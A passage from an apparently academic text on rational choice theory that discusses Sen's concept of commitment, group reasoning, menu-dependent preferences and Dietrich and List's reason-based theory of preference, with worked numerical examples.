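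The white residents of a segregated town might exchange reasons with one another for years and end up endorsing their contempt for their Black neighbours. Anderson can answer that they have broken the rules by excluding those neighbours, who would never endorse it. But a committed racist denies that Black people have equal authority to criticise him, so he will not accept the rules, and showing him that he has excluded people can't persuade him that he shouldn't.

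The *Hypatia* reviewer also thinks this failure allows the theory to account for the complexity of racism. Several of Anderson's examples do show that racism can involve more than a person's considered beliefs. The woman who laughs at the racist joke rejects her response on reflection. Lawmakers who deny Black people the vote to please white voters pass a law that expresses contempt, even if none of them feels any.

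### Counting expression among the results

A consequentialist can try to incorporate Anderson's theory. If it is good that Maya's present expresses friendship, we can count this as one of the results of giving it, so giving the chart and giving the cash no longer have the same outcome. On this view, Anderson has found a new kind of good result that people should produce along with the others.

Anderson and Pildes reply that expressing the right attitudes is not a goal to maximise. They compare it to speaking grammatically, which people should do even though they have no duty to increase the number of grammatical sentences in the world. Suppose Maya's mother is in hospital, and Maya could use visiting hours to write a newspaper column that would persuade five readers to visit their own mothers. If her goal were to maximise expressions of love for mothers, she should write the column. But Maya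 loves her own mother and has no particular interest in the total.

The consequentialist can adjust the theory again by letting Maya give special weight to her own mother and her own conduct, so that she could rank visiting above writing the column. But this gives up the idea of a single best outcome that everyone should promote, because each reader would rank the outcomes differently. Maya's love would also still explain why her mother gets the extra weight, much as Anderson would say.

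Anderson has more difficulty explaining how bad a result people should accept to express the right attitude. In many cases they can avoid the bad result and still express the right attitude. If custom calls for a funeral so expensive that a widow could not feed her children afterwards, she can refuse it out of love for them, and Anderson would encourage people to invent a cheaper way to honour the dead. But sometimes the most effective way to help someone is disrespectful. Tom, for example, may have a problem he won't discuss, and Maya might be able to help him if she secretly read his letters. Anderson and Pildes say that we should pursue what is good for people only by means compatible with caring about them in the right way. If Tom is merely unhappy at work, it seems right that Maya should leave his letters alone. But if she has good reason to fear that he is about to kill himself, most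 people would think that she should read them.

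## Sen on commitment, and acting as a member of a group

People also act on promises, rules and duties to a group, even when they feel no particular love for anyone involved. Maya might go to the boatyard on Saturday only because she told her brother she would. Amartya Sen calls this *commitment*, and he thinks it is a bigger problem for economic theory than kindness is.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen imagines how strangers would treat each other if they cared only about themselves. A visitor asks the way to the railway station. A local man points to the post office instead, and asks him to post a letter on the way. The visitor agrees, intending to open it and see if it contains anything valuable. Real people usually give honest directions, even to strangers they will never see again. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* lists truthfulness among Sen's examples of behaviour that seems to involve commitment,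 along with voting, contributing to public goods and working conscientiously.

### Sympathy, commitment and two apples

Sen contrasts commitment with *sympathy*, his term for concern about others that affects one's own welfare. If knowing that the police are torturing prisoners makes you sick, that is sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment.

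He illustrates the difference with two boys, whom we can call Alan and Bill. They find a large apple and a small one, and Alan tells Bill to choose. Bill takes the large apple, and Alan complains that this is unfair. Bill asks which apple Alan would have taken. Alan says the small one, and Bill replies that Alan has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

Bill would be right if Alan would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, that is, because he would be happier if Bill had the large one. Bill now has the large one, so Alan would have lost nothing. Sen thinks Alan's annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple even though this would have left him worse off, which would make his choice a case of commitment.

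A little arithmetic supports Sen here. Suppose that either boy would get 10 units of enjoyment from the large apple and 6 from the small one, and that Alan also gets $s$ units from each unit of Bill's enjoyment. Taking the small apple gives Alan $6 + 10s$, and taking the large one gives him $10 + 6s$. The small apple is better for him only if $s$ is greater than 1, which means he cares more about Bill's enjoyment than about his own. Few children care that much about another child's enjoyment, though many have learned not to take the bigger share.

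Even so, the case isn't conclusive. Peacock reports that the economist Geoffrey Brennan doubts whether it shows commitment at all. Alan may have been looking forward to seeming generous, in which case Bill deprived him of that pleasure. His annoyance shows that he cares about more than who gets which apple, but not that he cares about a principle. Peacock (2011), in *Sen's Apples*, uses the case to explain a type of commitment that consists in following social norms. On this reading, Alan accepts a rule that whoever chooses should leave the larger apple, and he is annoyed because Bill broke it. This fits Alan's complaint, which is about unfairness.

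### What makes an act committed

Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than another available act. This definition leaves out people whose duty happens to suit them. Suppose Maya's brother is bringing lunch and the weather is perfect, so a day on the boat is also what she would enjoy most. Sen therefore adds a broader definition, which includes a choice that maximises the person's expected welfare as long as that isn't her reason for making it. To apply it, we ask whether Maya would still have gone if she had expected a miserable day.

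Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that a committed person may expect her action to have any effect on her own welfare, from the best possible to the worst, and that her reason for acting is what makes her committed.

He also distinguishes sympathy as a feeling from action based on sympathy. You can be pleased that a friend has recovered from an illness without having helped. An action based on sympathy must benefit both someone else and the person who does it, and she would not do it without the prospect of that benefit to herself. Sen therefore calls such actions egoistic. Anderson took him to mean that the sympathetic person maximises her own welfare, but Peacock finds that Sen says only that she pursues it.

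Under Sen's first definition of commitment, an act can seem both sympathetic and committed. Suppose Maya helps a neighbour move a piano because his relief will cheer her up, though watching a film would have cheered her up more. She chooses less welfare than she could have had, which fits the definition. But she helps in order to feel better, so she also acts from sympathy. Peacock avoids the overlap by classifying the act according to her reason, which makes it sympathy.

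Wolf's mother with the butterfly costume is harder to place. She isn't sewing for her own pleasure, so she isn't acting from sympathy in Sen's sense. Peacock thinks a committed person must act on a moral reason, although he follows Sen in using "moral" broadly enough to include loyalty to a class or community. The angle of a costume's wings is hardly a moral matter even in that sense. But Sen's two definitions mention only the person's welfare and don't require her reason to be moral. It seems better to follow the definitions and count reasons of love as a kind of commitment, since otherwise Sen's scheme has no place for them.

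### Departing from one's own welfare and from one's own goals

In the 1980s, Sen divided the idea of self-interest into three assumptions, which Cudd sets out:

- *Self-centred welfare*: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- *Self-welfare goal*: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- *Self-goal choice*: she always chooses what best serves her own goals, whatever other people's goals may be.

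If someone feels sick at the news of torture, her welfare is not self-centred, but her only goal may still be to feel better. If Maya restores the boat for her father's sake and expects to be worse off, she is pursuing a goal other than her own welfare. She is still acting on her own goals, because she wants the boat restored.

Economists can give up the first two assumptions without changing their mathematics much, since they can include the boat or the prisoners in a person's ranking. Giving up self-goal choice would be more serious. If people don't always act on their own goals, an economist could know all of Maya's goals and how much each matters to her, and still be unable to predict what she will do.

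In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen rejects this assumption too. He argues that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even if those goals include concern for others. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he gives the example of an airline passenger in a sunny window seat. The man next to him wants to play a computer game and asks him to lower the blind so that the screen is visible. The passenger thinks the game is silly and that the man would do better to read the news, but he lowers the blind anyway. He neither wants the man to play nor thinks that playing will do the man any good, but he accepts that other people have goals of their own.

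### Cooperation with and without altruism

The prisoner's dilemma shows why Sen wants a motive besides concern for others. In the version described earlier, each player gets \$3 if both cooperate and \$1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets \$4 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player needn't care about the other as much as herself for cooperating to be the better choice. If each of the other's dollars is worth $w$ of her own to her, she values the four outcomes as follows:

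| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $3 + 3w$ | $4w$ |
| She defects | $4$ | $1 + w$ |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better for her when $3 + 3w > 4$. If the other defects, it is better when $4w > 1 + w$. Both conditions reduce to $w > 1/3$, because cooperating always costs her \$1 and gives the other player \$3.

Two people who each value the other's dollars at 50 cents are therefore no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because their altruism has changed the game. If they value them at 20 cents, they are still in one, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though each values mutual cooperation at 3.6 and mutual defection at 1.2.

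Commitment is supposed to explain how people can cooperate without changing the game in this way. Each player would still most like to be the lone defector, but she follows a rule, such as doing her part in a joint effort. In *Amartya Sen and Rational Choice*, Peacock (2020) traces how Sen's idea of commitment developed, including his suggestion that people can act on an "as-if" ranking. Each player acts *as if* she ranked mutual cooperation first, although she does not. If both do this, each gets \$3 instead of \$1. Peacock notes in the book's *Conclusion* that Sen stresses they then do better even by their true preferences.

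Game theorists who build all of a player's preferences into her payoffs would say that if she cooperates, the payoffs must have been wrong. But her reason for cooperating still affects what she will do when the stakes change. Suppose that cooperating still costs a player \$1 but now gives the other only \$1.50. If both cooperate, each ends up with \$1.50, and if neither does, each still gets \$1. An altruist who values the other's dollars at 50 cents will now defect, because the other's \$1.50 is worth only 75 cents to her. Someone who believes in doing her part may go on cooperating, and two such people would each end up with 50 cents more than two of the altruists.

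### Voting and the group

In her 2001 article on preference, Elizabeth Anderson develops Sen's idea by asking why people vote. She argues that altruism can't explain it, because an altruist asks what difference her act will make to other people, and in a large election a single vote almost never makes any. People must also care about more than the act of voting itself, since hardly anyone would vote if they knew that officials planned to throw the ballots away without counting them.

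The argument about altruism moves too quickly. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan point out that a vote has a tiny chance of producing an enormous benefit. Suppose that your vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, and that the better candidate would bring each of 300 million people a benefit worth \$50. The expected benefit of your vote is then

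$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 300{,}000{,}000 \times \$50 = \$1{,}500.$$

Your own share of the expected benefit is \$0.000005, so it would be foolish to vote for the sake of your own \$50. But if a stranger's dollar is worth 2 cents to you, your vote is worth about \$30 to you, which may be more than you value the hour you spend in a queue. A larger electorate needn't make much difference, because in a close election doubling the number of voters roughly halves the chance that one vote will be decisive but also doubles the number of people who benefit.

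The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If you think there is a 60 per cent chance that your candidate would bring everyone \$50 and a 40 per cent chance that she would cost everyone \$50, the expected benefit falls from \$1,500 to \$300. If instead your region is so one-sided that your vote has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of deciding the election, it falls to \$1.50. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan therefore show that altruism can give people a good reason to vote in a close election, but they do not show that people vote for this reason.

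An altruist would also stay at home if nobody was going to count her vote, so the uncounted ballots don't support Anderson's explanation over the altruistic one. A one-sided election in which officials count every vote is a better test. Altruism alone would give most people little reason to vote in it, yet many still do.

Anderson's own explanation is that voters think of themselves as members of a group, such as the citizens of a country or the supporters of a party. They ask "What should *we* do?" rather than "What should I do, given what everyone else will do?" If the answer is that we should elect a certain candidate, each member has a reason to do her share. Anderson thinks a person can't work out which principles it is rational to follow until she knows whether she is acting on her own or as a member of some group.

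The same reasoning leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who think of themselves as "us" compare what they could do together. If they both cooperate, each gets \$3, and if they both defect, each gets \$1. They conclude that they should both cooperate, and each does her part.

Acting as a member of a group is different from altruism, although a player who cared equally about both players would also cooperate. A simpler game, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach used in their work on group reasoning, shows the difference. Two people each choose "high" or "low" without conferring. If both choose high, each gets \$3. If both choose low, each gets \$1. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. High seems the obvious choice, but it is hard to justify by individual reasoning. Maya should choose high if she expects the other player to, and low if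 she expects him to choose low, and he is in the same position. Caring more about each other wouldn't help, because they already want the same outcome. But if each asks what the two of them should do together, the answer is to choose high, because that gives both of them the most.

Group reasoning doesn't always determine what each member should do. If a candidate needs 5,000 votes and has 9,000 supporters, they can elect her while 4,000 of them stay at home, so each supporter could hope to be one of the 4,000. Anderson needs a further principle about sharing the work fairly. Many voters seem to have such a principle in mind when they say they shouldn't leave voting to others.

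A member also needs some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way. If Maya reasons as one of a pair and the other player thinks only of himself, she gets nothing and he gets \$4. And a group may have bad aims. Cudd warns that people can be loyal to a bad cause, and that some oppressed people come to believe they deserve to be treated as inferiors. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the two who cooperate are criminals who keep quiet to protect each other.

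*Don't Explain* objects that group reasoning is less selfless than it looks. Although each player in the dilemma acts against her individual preferences, the two choose what is in their interest as a pair. This is right about the dilemma, where Anderson's account replaces a self-interested person with a self-interested pair. But groups can have other aims. The members of a lifeboat crew who ask what they should do may conclude that they should risk their lives for strangers.

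### Does a committed person act on her own goals?

The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that people often act from commitment, but he doesn't see how they could act without pursuing any goal of their own. Someone who acts intentionally is trying to achieve something and has some idea how. The airline passenger lowers the blind so that his neighbour can see the screen. Letting the neighbour see it is now the passenger's goal, even if he adopted it only because the neighbour asked.

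Pettit therefore distinguishes two things Sen might mean. In *goal-modifying* commitment, a person changes her own goals to take account of other people's. In *goal-displacing* commitment, other people's goals guide her action in place of her own. Pettit accepts that commitments modify goals. Cudd presents the difficulty with displacement as a dilemma. If the passenger's motive comes from outside him, it is hard to see how lowering the blind is his own action. If it comes from within him, it seems to be one of his goals after all.

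Cudd's solution is that people have "tacit commitments", which regulate what they do without their awareness. For example, Maya may go to the back of a queue without ever thinking about queues or deciding to respect them. This describes much everyday behaviour well, but it doesn't clearly answer Pettit, because people can be unaware of their goals as well. If someone asked Maya what she was doing, she could say that she was waiting her turn, even though she hadn't been thinking about it.

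Hans Bernhard Schmid looks for an answer in Anderson's account of groups. He thinks Sen's claim makes perfect sense if the goals in question are collective (Peter and Schmid 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). When Maya and her brother carry the mast together, getting it to the shed is *their* goal, and neither could achieve it alone. Pettit could correctly reply that each still has the goal of holding up one end. But Maya has this goal only because of what they are doing together, so we can't explain it by her goals alone.

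Hausman also accepts Sen's examples. But he treats a preference as a total evaluation, which commitment helps shape, so on his account the passenger who lowers the blind must prefer to lower it. As Peter and Schmid explain, Hausman and Pettit agree with Sen that economists have neglected commitment, but think rational choice theory can accommodate it.

Peacock's defence of Sen removes part of this disagreement. Economists commonly assume that the option a person chooses is at least as good *for her* as the others. Peacock argues that when Sen calls commitment "counter-preferential", he means that someone who acts from commitment may have a reason that doesn't depend on the option being at least as good for her, not that she ranks it below another option. Hausman can agree, because he never meant his total rankings to measure how good things are for the person.

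The disagreement about goals remains. Peacock says Sen refuses to assume that every choice has a goal behind it, whether the person's own welfare or something else. Rules are the best evidence for Sen's position, because a rule can limit how people pursue their goals without being one more thing for them to bring about. Suppose Alan's goal were for as many children as possible to leave the larger apple. He should then take it himself if that would get two other children to leave it. But a boy who accepts the rule will think that *he* shouldn't take the larger apple, whatever the other children do. Pettit can reply that Alan's goal is to keep the rule himself. This saves the claim that all intentional action serves a goal, but only by counting whatever a person is trying to do as one of her goals.

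Pettit is right that nobody acts intentionally without a goal in that wide sense. In a narrower sense, a person's goals are the things she wants to happen. She would be pleased if they came about without her help and disappointed if they didn't. The passenger does not have his neighbour's playing the game as a goal in this sense, since he might well be relieved if the computer's battery died just as he reached for the blind. Sen is right that people sometimes act against their goals in the narrower sense, and this is enough to explain how someone can cooperate while still wishing she could get away with defecting. But it doesn't show that she acts against her preferences in Hausman's sense. Hausman can say that the passenger, once asked, ranks lowering the blind above refusing, although nobody could tell from that ranking alone that he was hoping for a flat battery.

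## Whether a preference ranking can represent every kind of reason

A total ranking can represent a neighbour's request to lower the blind. Good manners are harder to represent because they can reverse someone's choice between two options when a third becomes available. In Sen's example, a dinner guest would like an apple. If the fruit basket has one apple when it reaches her, she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If it has two, she takes one.

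Let $n$ stand for a guest taking nothing and $a$ for her taking a particular apple. When the basket holds one apple, she picks $n$ over $a$, so a utility function would need $u(n) > u(a)$. When it holds two, she picks $a$ over $n$, so it would need $u(a) > u(n)$. No function can satisfy both, and her choices violate the weak axiom. Yet there seems to be nothing wrong with her. A guest who switched between $n$ and $a$ for no reason would make the same choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as her aims, values or norms.

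The usual repair is to describe the options more fully. In the first case the guest would be taking the last apple, and in the second she would be leaving another for someone else. If she prefers taking an apple and leaving another to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, she picks her highest-ranked available option both times.

In another of Sen's cases, this sort of redescription is plainly right. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept. If he had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have stayed at home. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this by separating what is on the menu from what you care about. You learn something about the house from the longer menu. Suppose that tea in a drug-free house is worth 1 to you, staying at home 0, and tea in a house where people take cocaine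 −2. If you think at first there is a 10 per cent chance that people take cocaine there, accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so you go. Once he offers cocaine, accepting is worth −2, so you stay at home.

The polite guest learns nothing new about the apple, so her case needs a different explanation. Bossert and Suzumura treat the rule about last apples as a limit on what she may choose, not part of what she wants. In their model, a norm is a list of menus, each paired with an option people may not pick from it, and a rational person picks whatever she ranks highest among the remaining options. The guest can then rank any apple above taking nothing and still decline the last one, because the norm forbids choosing it.

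Both repairs fit what the guest does, but they attribute different preferences to her. If we redescribe the apple, she would rather have nothing than take the last one, whereas if we treat the norm as a limit, she wants the apple but the norm forbids taking it. The second account seems closer to Sen's committed people, who may wish that the rule did not apply. The repairs can also lead to different predictions. If the guest has not eaten for two days, the first repair allows that hunger could make her prefer the last apple to nothing and take it. Under the second, a strict limit would still stop her, unless the norm makes an exception for hungry guests.

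### What free redescription costs

Suppose Maya picks the boat over the shift one Saturday, the shift over resting the next, and resting over the boat on the third, and can't say why. A theorist can remove this cycle the same way as Jack's, by labelling each option with the menu it came from. He then assigns a utility of 1 to every labelled option she picked and 0 to every one she passed over. Each labelled option appears on only one menu, so the numbers can never conflict, and she counts as maximising utility whatever she picks.

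Dietrich and List's *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) uses an argument of this kind to show that choices can count against preference maximisation only if we also have a hypothesis about what the options are. Treating norms as limits doesn't avoid the problem. Bossert and Suzumura let a norm forbid any options as long as it leaves at least one on each menu, so a theorist could say that a norm forbade everything Maya passed over.

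Dietrich and List point out that other sciences also depend on such hypotheses. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury did not move as Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. His proposal saved the theory for a time and gave astronomers something to look for. The description "taking the last apple" is useful in the same way, because it suggests that the guest will also leave the last biscuit, and that she will finish the fruit when she is at home alone. By contrast, the theorist's labels for Maya's Saturdays imply nothing about menus she hasn't yet faced.

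### Broome's restriction

John Broome wants to limit the distinctions a theorist may draw. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that Maurice can deny that his preferences form a cycle. Staying at home will make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore ranks four outcomes, from best to worst: staying at home after turning down Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

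Broome suggests two possible rules for handling distinctions between outcomes. The first, which Hausman takes up, separates outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets a theorist draw any distinction, but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference between them makes a preference rational. Under either rule, Maurice's preferences are in order if it is rational to mind looking like a coward, and irrational if it is not.

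The transitivity axiom can't settle which it is, so we need a judgement about reasons. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome thinks this defeats a popular view of rationality, held by "moderate Humeans", that no preference is irrational on its own but some combinations are. To forbid Maurice's combination, moderate Humeans would have to say that he may not prefer one way of staying at home to the other. But then they would be calling a single preference irrational, which their view rules out. Broome concludes that they must either give up their view or accept that rationality allows any pattern of choices.

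The philosopher James Dreier tries to save the moderate view by asking Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home after turning down Rome. Maurice can never face this choice, but he can imagine it, and if he would rather be at home, then the alternative he turned down matters to him. Someone who had failed to notice the cycle in his preferences could not defend them this way.

Mamou objects that the test can exclude people with an equally good excuse. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she isn't afraid of looking like a coward. She prefers home to Rome because Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing, so she may well prefer the mountains to any way of staying at home, in which case she fails Dreier's test. Dreier could ask her about every imaginary comparison, but that is a lot to require before calling someone rational.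 Mamou thinks that judging descriptions of the options requires a separate theory, and that decision theory just takes for granted that a description captures what matters to the person.

Dreier and Broome seem to be answering different questions. To predict that a superstitious passenger will refuse a seat in row 13, an economist has to include the row number in the description of the options, even if it is silly to care about it. Including it makes a claim about the passenger's motivating reasons. To decide whether his preferences are rational, we also need to know whether the row number gives him a normative reason. In both cases, we need to know something about reasons before we can list the options.

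### Dietrich and List's theory

Dietrich and List make this dependence on reasons explicit. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive a person's preferences from two things. The first is the set $M$ of properties that currently motivate her, which can change. The second is a *weighing relation*, written $\geq$, which compares sets of properties and stays the same. She compares two options by looking only at the motivating properties that each one has:

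$$x \succeq_M y \ \text{ exactly when } \ \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \geq \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}.$$

Suppose that three properties can motivate Maya on a Saturday: "honours my father", which only the boat has, "pays", which only the shift has, and "is comfortable", which only resting has. Her weighing relation is

$$\{\text{honours my father}\} > \{\text{pays}\} > \{\text{is comfortable}\} > \varnothing,$$

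where $\varnothing$ is the empty set. On Thursday she is thinking only about money and comfort. On Friday she comes across a photograph of her father at the tiller.

| | What she sees in the boat | In the shift | In resting | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | nothing | pays | is comfortable | shift, rest, boat |
| Friday | honours my father | pays | is comfortable | boat, shift, rest |

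She hasn't learned anything, since she always knew whose boat it was. In standard theory, a person's preferences over fully described outcomes are fixed, and only new information can change her preferences over actions. In this theory, her preferences over the outcomes themselves change because she attends to a different set of properties.

Dietrich and List show that a weighing relation of this kind exists if and only if a person's preferences obey two axioms. (The proof assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate her, the properties they share can also motivate her on their own.)

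1. If two options have the same motivating properties, she is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties start to motivate her, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two options stays the same.

The first axiom implies that on Thursday Maya is indifferent between the boat and any other unpaid, uncomfortable job. The second implies that the photograph can't change her preference between the shift and resting, because neither honours her father.

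People may seem to violate the second axiom. Dietrich and List imagine a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He switches to the vegan restaurant when "Bordeaux wine is served" becomes a motivating reason for him, although neither place serves wine. They answer that thinking about wine must also have made him care whether the food is sophisticated. That is plausible, but if a theorist can always find another property that has begun to motivate the person, the second axiom rules out nothing, just as the weak axiom rules out nothing if the options can always be redescribed.

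In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) show how further assumptions make the theory testable. For example, suppose that at most three properties can motivate a person at once. An option either has or lacks each property, so she has at most $2^3 = 8$ sets of properties to compare. If she ranks nine options with no ties, the assumption is false.

In the simplest version of the theory, each property has a fixed weight, and a person adds up the weights of an option's motivating properties. But the theory also allows the importance of one property to depend on others. Maya might enjoy her brother's company on the boat but find it a nuisance when she is trying to rest. Adding the property "my brother is there" would then improve one set of properties and worsen another, so no single weight could represent it.

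The weighing relation need not even be transitive. Suppose someone is choosing among a car that is fast and big, one that is fast and green, and one that is big and green. When she thinks only about speed and size, speed matters more to her. When she thinks only about size and greenness, size matters more, but when she thinks only about speed and greenness, greenness does. Her preferences can be transitive in each case even though the weighing relation is circular. Dietrich and List prove that this can't happen if every possible combination of properties has an option with exactly that combination. If she also had to rank a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green while thinking about all three properties, a transitive ranking of those cars would rule out a circular weighing relation.

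This theory can also address Broome's question about what it is rational to care about. Dietrich and List suggest replacing the properties that motivate a person with those that ought to. Someone's preferences can then go wrong because she is moved by the wrong properties, as when a politician supports an invasion to secure cheap oil. They can also go wrong because she weighs the right properties badly, as when a politician considers both the oil and the deaths and decides that the oil matters more. The theory does not specify which properties ought to count.

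### The guest and the smell of chocolate

In their 2016 article, Dietrich and List extend the theory to properties that an option has only in a particular context. The same apple can be the last one in one basket and not in another, so taking it can be rude in the first case and polite in the second. Sen's guest has two motivating properties, "I get an apple" and "polite", and she weighs them as follows:

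$$\{\text{I get an apple, polite}\} > \{\text{polite}\} > \{\text{I get an apple}\}.$$

With one apple in the basket, she compares $\{\text{polite}\}$ with $\{\text{I get an apple}\}$ and takes nothing. With two apples, she can take one and still be polite, so she takes one. Her motives and her weighing relation are the same in both cases.

Dietrich and List describe Polite Pauline, who never takes the last fruit of its kind if she can avoid it, and otherwise takes the biggest. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. If her host adds a second big banana, she takes a banana. Weak-willed William has the same manners until someone puts a chocolate-covered pear in the basket. The smell makes him forget about politeness, and he grabs the biggest fruit.

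Pauline and William both break the weak axiom, so an economist using the standard theory cannot distinguish good manners from a lapse of attention. Here the difference is clear because Pauline always cares about the same properties, one of which depends on what else is in the basket, while the properties William cares about change with the smell of the room.

But their choices alone can't prove that this account of William is right. Dietrich and List show that for every model in which a person's motives change, there is another that produces the same choices from constant motives. For example, William might always care about the pair of facts "this is polite and there is no chocolate here". That is a strange thing to care about, and Dietrich and List would reject it on grounds of simplicity or psychological evidence. We could also ask William what he cares about.

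Working with properties lets us predict choices from menus a person has never seen, whereas a ranking of apples and bananas implies nothing about mangoes. Suppose we have only watched Pauline choose between apples and bananas, and her host now offers her two small mangoes and a big papaya. If she cares only about size and politeness, this menu is the same to her as the one with two small apples and a big banana, so we can predict that she will take a mango.

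How far we can trust such predictions depends on how much we have observed. Dietrich and List describe three ways of making them. The most cautious is to predict only when a new menu offers exactly the same sets of properties as an old one, including properties that don't motivate the person. We could not predict Pauline's choice this way if "is a mango" were among the properties we listed. A bolder way is to ignore the properties that don't motivate her, but still require the surroundings to match an occasion we have observed. The boldest is to ignore, in addition, any difference in surroundings that we have not already found to change her motives.

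William's case shows the danger of the boldest approach. If we have observed him only when no chocolate was present, his behaviour looks exactly like Pauline's, so we would wrongly predict good manners when the chocolate-covered pear is available. Under the middle approach, we would make no prediction, because we have never observed him near chocolate.

### An old theory under a new name

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, calls the theory "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", with some added flexibility. The earlier calculation used multi-attribute utility theory to score Maya's options on loyalty, money and comfort. If we set the weight of loyalty to zero before she finds the photograph, the boat's score for that period falls from 0.54 to 0.04 and the other scores stay the same. She would then rank the shift first, rest second and the boat last, as she did on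 Thursday in the table.

Schwarz means this partly as praise, since he is already a fan of the older theory, which Dietrich and List mention as related work. They add an account of how preferences change when different properties become salient. Schwarz agrees that this is new and interesting, though he is not entirely convinced by it. He also points out that we don't need it to explain menu dependence. In the polite guest example, it is enough to count politeness as a property.

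His main doubt is whether the theory tells us what a reason is. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you like the taste, and your host serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. A model in which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts your choice just as well. To exclude that model, we have to say that the colour wasn't your reason. But then we are using the idea of a reason to identify the motivating properties, so we can't use those properties to explain what a reason is.

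Dietrich and List can partly answer this by changing the colour of the cup. If you still choose coffee when it comes in a blue cup, the colour was not your reason for choosing it. This test gives an observer evidence about which properties are your reasons, though it doesn't define "reason".

Schwarz also describes reasons that the theory seems to leave out. If someone asks why you are carrying an umbrella, you might say that it's raining. You value being warm and dry, and the rain is a reason only because it means an umbrella will keep you that way. Schwarz therefore distinguishes facts that matter to a person in themselves from facts about how her options would bring these about. In his view, Dietrich and List model only the first kind.

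They could try to include the second kind by treating the rain as a feature of the context and ranking "umbrella and rain" above "rain" alone. This fits what you do on an ordinary wet day, but it would also lead us to expect you to put up an umbrella in a covered arcade whenever it rained outside. A model in which you want to stay dry and have beliefs about what will keep you dry correctly predicts that you would leave the umbrella down in the arcade, without needing a special exception.

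### Recasting duties as goals

If politeness can count as a property of an option, so can being permitted. Dietrich and List give the example of a professor who will vote for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against it if they haven't. The reform and its effects would be the same either way. We can model her with a property, "permissible in this context", that always motivates her and outweighs everything else.

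A defender of preference maximisation may reply that we don't need to mention duties. We can say that the professor wants to avoid a reform brought in by improper means. She ranks "reform after proper procedures" first, "no reform" second and "reform after a breach" third. Philosophers call this move *consequentialising*, because it turns a duty into a view about which outcomes are best.

If the results of each act are certain, the move always works, for the same reason that the theorist could represent Maya's three erratic Saturdays. But the goals it produces can be peculiar. Alan's rule about the larger apple was not a goal of getting as many children as possible to follow it, and a promise is similar. Maya may refuse to break a promise today even if keeping it means she will break two next month. To represent her choice, we have to give her the goal of *her* not breaking a promise *today*,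 and next month she will need a different goal. It would be odd to say that she keeps the promise because of this goal, since she has the goal because she made the promise. Anderson similarly thinks we care about most states of affairs because we care about the people in them.

When outcomes are uncertain, turning a duty into a goal can also change what a person should do. Suppose Maya would not deliberately break a promise to her brother for any amount of money. To represent this, let earning \$1,000 while keeping the promise have a utility of 1, earning nothing while keeping it 0, and breaking it −100, however much she earns. Now someone offers her \$1,000 for an errand on the way to the boatyard, with a 0.5 per cent chance that it will make her miss the day. The errand has an expected utility of 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−100) = 0.495, so she should accept. If the chance were 2 per cent, the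 expected utility would be −1.02, and she should refuse.

Many people would find that reasonable, since almost anything one does on the way to an appointment carries some risk of missing it. But someone who thinks it wrong to take *any* such risk for money will refuse the errand at every probability above zero. She then violates the continuity axiom, as Arlo does if he refuses every gamble that carries a risk of torture, and no assignment of ordinary numbers can represent her preferences. Expected utility theory can therefore match only duties that allow some trade-off with risk, although a ranking of outcomes that are sure to happen can match any duty.

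### What successful prediction could settle

If someone asks why you became a teacher and not a banker, you could say that you preferred teaching. Dietrich and List think it would be better to say that you saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and help people learn. Both answers are compatible with your choice, but only the second shows what might have changed it. Similarly, a theorist who assigns 1 to everything a person picked and 0 to everything else has represented that person's choices without explaining them.

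The polite guest may leave the last apple because she is afraid of looking greedy, because she wants someone else to have it, or because she follows a rule. All three motives fit the two choices Sen describes. Now suppose the other guests are out of the room but will be back for more fruit. She will take the apple if she only fears looking greedy, but not if she wants to leave it for them. If everyone else has gone home and the host is about to throw the fruit away, a guest who was leaving the apple for others will take it, while one who follows the rule strictly may still not. A theorist who had recorded only that she prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple could not have predicted what she would do in either case.

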